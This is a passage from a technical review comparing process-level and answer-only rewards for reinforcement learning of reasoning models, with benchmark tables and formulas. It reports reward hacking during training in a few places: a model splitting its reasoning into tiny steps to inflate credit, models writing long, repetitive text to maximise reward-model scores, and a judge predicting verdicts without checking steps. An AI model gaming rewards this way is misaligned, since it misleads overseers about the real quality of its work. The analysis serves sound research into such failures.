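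These results don't directly measure whether a model can detect its own mistakes. A challenge points to a possible error and often supplies another answer, whereas in an ordinary trace the model has to detect the error without help. The two situations also produce opposite failures. Before training, Qwen3-8B abandoned almost half of its right answers when the challenge was wrong, but when the researchers only asked it to review its answer, it kept it 95% of the time.

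The case closest to unaided repair is when both the first answer and the challenge are wrong. Accuracy-only training didn't help there. The model found the right answer 3.5% of the time before training and 3.1% after, compared with 4.3% for Self-Disagreement.

### Judges rewarded only for their verdict

Answer-only training can improve error detection when detecting errors helps the model earn its reward. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge solutions by writing out their reasoning, labeling each step as valid or invalid, and then giving a verdict on the outcome. The model receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels.

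GRPO gives the judge's reasoning and step labels the same credit as its verdict. A judge that checks the steps carefully is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training can reinforce careful checking even though the training data has no step labels. The researchers used only about 3,200 solutions, each labeled for its outcome.

Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score for finding the first error on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7. A version of the model designed for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. When the first model had to give its labels without writing out any reasoning, training improved its score by only 0.7 points, rather than 13.9.

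The gains were smaller for agent tasks, where average accuracy in finding the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. ProcessBench uses a different measure, but step checking also improved less here relative to the improvement in verdicts. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence, without taking any clearly wrong step.

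They explain the difference with a lower bound on what the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the written reasoning *Z* contains about the true step labels *Y*, beyond what the model's internal representation *R* contained before it began writing. On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the outcome *D* at that point. The next term depends on the judge's error rate *P*ₑ, and the last is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if we knew which steps were valid.

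Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, or 1 bit, and the judge's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels almost determine the outcome, leaving 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If they leave 0.5 bits, as they might in an agent task, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits. The formula helps explain why mathematics benefits more, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge finds the error, because identifying one wrong step among ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3 bits and this bound never exceeds 1 bit.

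Training can also improve a model's verdicts on solutions without improving how it checks the steps. One 7-billion-parameter model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly checking the steps.

A judge can also earn reward on a repaired trace without noticing the errors. The table shows what three judges would earn on the divisibility example, where the answer is right.

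| What the judge notices | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the double count nor its repair | Right answer | 1 |
| The double count and its repair | Right answer | 1 |
| The double count but not its repair | Wrong answer | 0 |

A judge that recognises the repair gets a higher reward than one that treats the error as permanent, but a judge that misses both the error and the repair gets the same reward as one that recognises the repair. The judge has a reason to notice the double count only in failed traces, such as the one that stops at 35. To learn about repairs from verdicts alone, a judge would need to see traces with similar mistakes, some of which the model fixes and some of which it doesn't.

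## Does rewarding recovery work better than checking only the final answer?

Rewarding the reasoning in a trace has usually beaten rewarding only the final answer by a few percentage points. But only one experiment isolates the effect of accounting for repaired errors. In another, rewarding every check and correction did no better than rewarding the final answer. The models trained in these comparisons have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests are in mathematics.

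Earlier sections described all but two of the methods in the table below. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) taught models to alternate between solving a problem and checking the solution, then compared rewarding every attempt and check with rewarding only the last answer. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which rewards the part of a failed trace before its first error and ignores any later repair.

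| Reward | Model trained | Baseline | Extra information | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | Qwen3, 4B | Answer-only training | Human step labels, solutions marked right or wrong | +2.4 on six tests (63.0 to 65.4) |
| ReasonFlux-PRM | Distilled Qwen, 7B | Answer-only training | GPT-4o's judgments and outlines | +4.4 on AIME 2024 (50.2 to 54.6), +5.2 on MATH-500 (89.6 to 94.8) |
| RLERR | Distilled Qwen, 7B | Same model before reinforcement learning | GPT-4o's scores | +2.9 on AIME 2024 (60.2 to 63.1) |
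| Every attempt and check | Three models, 7B to 8B | Last answer only | None | −0.4, +0.1 and −2.1 on seven tests |
| CRM with answer check | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Answer-only training | Step labels from rollouts | +6.0 on six tests (43.7 to 49.7) |
| VPPO | Three models, 4B to 8B | Answer-only training | A PRM that locates the first error | +1.7, +1.4 and +1.9 on eight tests |

CRM and VPPO don't specifically reward repairs, yet both outperform training that checks only the final answer. Beating that baseline is therefore not enough to show that rewarding recovery helps.

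### Removing only the repair term

Gan and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model with several PRMs, keeping the questions and training budget fixed. They used a PRM's scores only on questions where all eight sampled answers were wrong. This rule comes from *VeriGate* (2026), which describes answer checks as reliable but sparse, and PRMs as more detailed but open to bias and exploitation.

| Training reward | Average on six tests |
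|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.2% |
| Final answer only | 63.0% |
| With an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels | 59.0% |
| With a value model trained on outcomes | 62.9% |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.3% |
| With RSP, repair removed | 63.2% |
| With RSP | 65.4% |

Only RSP brought a clear gain over answer-only training, though every PRM in the table provided some signal on those questions, where answer-only GRPO has none. Having a signal there doesn't seem to explain RSP's gain by itself. The ordinary PRM left the model slightly worse than before training.

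Removing the repair term from RSP cut its lead over answer-only training from 2.4 points to 0.2. This is the clearest evidence that modelling repair helps, because both versions of RSP started from the same model and were trained on the same labels.

But the lead over answer-only training comes entirely from one test. On AIME, the model scored 38.9% with RSP and 23.3% with answer-only training, a difference of about five problems in thirty. On the other five tests, it averaged 70.7% with RSP and 70.9% with answer-only training. The paper gives only the overall average for the version without repair, and getting four fewer AIME problems right out of thirty would be enough to explain its 2.2-point drop.

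The amount of outcome data mattered about as much as the repair term. When Gan and colleagues raised the ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 9:1, the average after reinforcement learning rose from about 63.2% to 65.8%. At 1:1, the full RSP did no better than the version without repair did at the usual 3:1.

The experiment also doesn't test a reward for successful repairs. The repaired divisibility trace ends in the right answer, 40, so its group would receive only the final-answer reward and RSP would never score it. In the traces that RSP does score, any repair was followed by another mistake or left one uncorrected. The repair term can still credit the sound steps between a repair and the next mistake, or help the verifier learn more from outcome labels.

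### When the reward comes from a stronger model

ReasonFlux-PRM produced larger gains on individual tests, but it was trained on GPT-4o's judgments of each step and on outlines that GPT-4o wrote. The answer-only baseline used neither, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model's knowledge of mathematics.

Zou and colleagues also tried an ordinary PRM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, in the same role. It had not been trained on thinking traces, so the comparison helps separate the effect of that training from the effect of using a PRM at all. With the Qwen PRM, the distilled model reached 92.8% on MATH-500. This was 3.2 points above answer-only training, more than half of ReasonFlux-PRM's gain. On AIME 2024, the Qwen PRM added only 1.0 point, compared with 4.4 for ReasonFlux-PRM. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long thinking traces by default, ReasonFlux-PRM raised MATH-500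 accuracy from 73.6% to 77.2%, and the Qwen PRM raised it to 74.8%.

The reward combines the answer check with the PRM's score for the whole trace:

$$r = (1-\beta)\,r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,r_{\text{PRM}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a β of 0.1 gave 73.6% on MATH-500, the same as answer-only training, and a β of 0.8 gave 76.8%. At 0.8, a right answer adds only 0.2 to the reward, so a wrong answer earns more than a right one if its PRM score is over 0.25 higher. This leaves a lot of room for exploitation, but the rise in accuracy suggests there wasn't much in that run.

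Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of mixture, which they attribute to Zou and colleagues, and got the opposite result. They used the same Qwen PRM to train three Qwen3 models, and the mixture did worse than answer-only GRPO on all three, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The two studies used different models and training questions, and may have weighted the mixture differently. Whether averaging step scores into the reward helps therefore seems to depend on details that neither study isolates.

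RLERR relies on GPT-4o even more directly, using it to score the reflections during training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report no run that started from the same point and rewarded only the final answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 60.2% to 63.1%, but without that comparison we can't tell whether the reflection reward contributed. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92.4% to 92.2%. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, where accuracy rose from 48.7% to 57.0%.

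The paper also lists AReaL-boba-RL-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model trained with extensive reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7% on AIME 2024, 49.4% on AIME 2025 and 93.8% on MATH-500. RLERR's model scored slightly higher on AIME 2024 and slightly lower on AIME 2025 (48.1%) and MATH-500 (92.2%). The training data and methods differ, so this comparison can't replace the missing run, but it shows that a model can reach similar accuracy in mathematics without this reward.

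Wang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with only the answer reward, only the reflection reward, or both. On AIME 2024, accuracy levelled off at around 42–44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with the combination. That peak flatters the combination, because accuracy on 30 problems fluctuates during training and the highest point includes some luck. In the paper's main results, the same model trained with RLERR scores 44.2%, barely above the range for answer-only training.

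### Rewarding every attempt and check

Ma and colleagues avoid these confounds because both of their rewards need only the answer key. Each model writes a solution and then a check that ends in a verdict. It tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct".

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 to 4,600 examples. Each example contained the model's own failed attempts, each followed by a check that recognised the failure, and ended with a correct solution. Training covered the checks and the final solution but not the failed attempts, so the models didn't learn to imitate the mistakes.

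Reinforcement learning then used one of two rewards. The outcome-level reward gave the whole response 1 if its last solution was right and −1 if it wasn't. The process-level reward scored each solution and each check separately, giving 1 for a correct solution or verdict and −1 for an incorrect one.

Suppose a model answers 35 to the divisibility problem, rejects that answer, gives 40 and accepts it. Its process-level rewards for these four steps are −1, 1, 1 and 1, which total 2. A model that answers 40 and accepts it at once gets 1 and 1, which also total 2, so a method that credited every step with the total would treat a fixed mistake as equal to a right first answer. Ma and colleagues instead credit each solution or check only with its own reward, relative to the average for other steps that followed the same sequence of earlier rewards. The wrong 35 therefore counts against the model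 even though a correction follows, and training doesn't encourage deliberate errors.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Process-level reward | Outcome-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |

The more detailed, process-level reward brought no advantage on these seven-test averages. Ma and colleagues suggest that outcome-level training lets stronger models explore more freely and that process-level guidance suits weaker ones. The Llama results don't fit this explanation, since Llama was the weakest of the three models after fine-tuning and gained the most from the outcome-level reward. Half of Llama's 2.1-point difference between the two rewards comes from three problems on a 40-problem AMC test, but the outcome-level version matched or beat the process-level version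 on all seven tests.

Ma and colleagues also measured verification and correction directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both rewards led the model to fix more of its wrong first answers and change fewer right ones to wrong. The process-level reward improved the overall accuracy of the model's verdicts more. The outcome-level reward more consistently raised the share of wrong answers that the model caught and the share of accepted answers that were right. Those two measures affect the final answer more directly, which may explain why better overall verdicts didn't produce better results.

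When training used answers sampled in advance, which takes less compute, the process-level reward scored 61.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 61.2% for the reward that checks only the final answer. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, it scored 44.1% compared with 44.3%. These differences are too small to favour either reward.

The outcome-level models had already learned from examples of checking and correction, so the final-answer reward could strengthen that behavior. The experiment doesn't show that answer-only training would do as well on a model that rarely checks its work.

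### Crediting only the steps before the first error

VPPO needs no judgment about repairs. A response with the right answer earns full credit, however many mistakes the model made and fixed along the way. For a wrong answer, a PRM finds the first step that scores below 0.8, and the steps before it form the good prefix. Each token then gets a credit of

$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

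The method averages the credits within each response, averages those values across the group, and subtracts the result from every token's credit.

Suppose all four answers in a group double count and stop at 35, and steps 1 and 2 make up half of each trace. The average credit is 0.25. Training encourages the two correct counts, at +0.25, and discourages the double count and everything after it, at −0.25. Answer-only GRPO would get no training signal from this group.

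Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. The steps before the first error, called the good prefix, made up 34% of the steps on average. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model failed eight problems in all 32 attempts but solved each of them when it continued from at least one good prefix. Each problem could have up to 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each, or 1,024 further attempts, so some of these successes may come from the extra sampling.

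They also prove that, for an idealised tree of reasoning with *H* steps and few correct paths, answer-only training needs at least about 2^*H*/*H* samples, while their reward needs at most a number proportional to *H*, ignoring logarithmic factors in both cases. This shows why credit for partial progress could matter most on long, hard problems, though the result depends on finding the first error reliably.

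An early version of VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, meaning all the correct steps before the error. Because labels such as "Step 3" defined the steps, the model learned to gain extra reward by splitting its reasoning into many tiny steps. Text that would have been part of one large wrong step then counted as small correct steps in the prefix. Liu and colleagues reduced this by withholding the reward from the last part of the prefix, over a length equal to that of the question.

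The final version beat answer-only GRPO on all three Qwen3 models, by 1.4 to 1.9 points. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the reward isn't the only difference between them. The gains are close to RSP's gain of 2.4 points, which weakens the case that a verifier must recognise repairs to be useful in training.

VPPO does not account for repairs, but this matters only in traces with wrong answers. In the modified divisibility example, the model miscounts the multiples of 4 as 14, later corrects the double count, and ends at 41. The first error is in step 1, so there is no good prefix, and VPPO treats the later correction the same as the miscount. Such cases were probably uncommon in this study because the models wrote numbered solutions rather than long thinking traces. Reasoning models repair more errors along the way, so training them with VPPO could lose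 more useful credit.

### Training without an answer check

Zhang and colleagues, who designed CRM, also trained models using reward models instead of final-answer checks. Whether the reward model was an ordinary PRM or PQM, a PRM that learns to rank steps, the reward rose quickly while accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed early in training. The models had learned to write long, repetitive text that earned high rewards. Their final results averaged about 37% across six tests, compared with 43.7% for training that checked only the final answer.

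CRM didn't collapse, and it averaged 48.5% without an answer check and 49.7% with one. It can't represent recovery, so modelling repair can't explain its stability or its lead. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to the link between CRM's step rewards and the chance of a correct final answer. CRM's training labels also came from rollouts whose answers had been checked, so it had learned from an answer key even when the reinforcement learning didn't use one.

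Some of CRM's lead may be due to chance. On AIME 2024, the model solved 13 of 30 problems without the answer check and 10 with it, even though the check adds accurate information. In Gan and colleagues' setup, reinforcement learning with their version of CRM averaged 61.1%, below the 63.0% for answer-only training. They used CRM's scores only when every answer was wrong, whereas Zhang and colleagues used them for all answers. A method's rank in one study is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do under another training rule.

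*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process reward model (PRM) scores can reward fluent but wrong traces. Its method removes the PRM's average bias on wrong answers and gives less weight to unstable scores. In its ablations, the gains came from these two corrections, not just from adding process rewards.

### Choosing answers and finding errors

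Outcome labels work nearly as well as step labels for choosing among finished answers. In Gan and colleagues' Best-of-N tests on MATH-500, averaged over six models and several values of N, RSP picked a correct answer 74.4% of the time, or 74.2% when trained without step labels. A value model that used the final outcome as the label for every step reached 73.9%. On the one set of answers from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, where repairs should matter most, RSP scored 63.3% and the value model 62.4%.

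Finding the first error is different. The table shows what RSP lost in each task when the researchers removed one kind of label.

| Labels removed | Best-of-N | Beam search | Finding the first error (ProcessBench F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | −0.2 | −2.7 | −9.6 |
| Outcome labels | −2.4 | −12.5 | −7.5 |

Without step labels, RSP's ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. The value model scored only 37.6, probably because it learns to mark every step of a failed solution as wrong, including correct steps before the mistake. Outcome labels mattered more in beam search, where a verifier must predict which unfinished traces will succeed. The two kinds of label come from different sets of solutions, and outcome-labelled solutions made up three-quarters of the training data, so the table doesn't compare equal amounts of information.

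The 9.6-point loss doesn't mean that finding errors always requires step labels. The judges that Fan and colleagues rewarded only for their verdicts scored up to 85.2 on ProcessBench. To see where this ability came from, the researchers trained one of their two base models in other ways:

| Training method | Solutions labelled by outcome | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods that give step scores without written reasoning | 3,200 | 26.7 and 28.6 |
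| The same two methods | 197,000 | 41.5 and 45.3 |
| Written reasoning, rewarded for the verdict | 3,200 | 77.7 |

A version trained on rollout labels scored 61.7, slightly below the 63.8 the model scored before any training, so even step-level labels didn't improve on asking the model to reason about the solution. The written reasoning seems to matter more than the kind of label, but it makes verification slower because the judge has to write an analysis of every solution, while RSP scores all the steps in a single pass.
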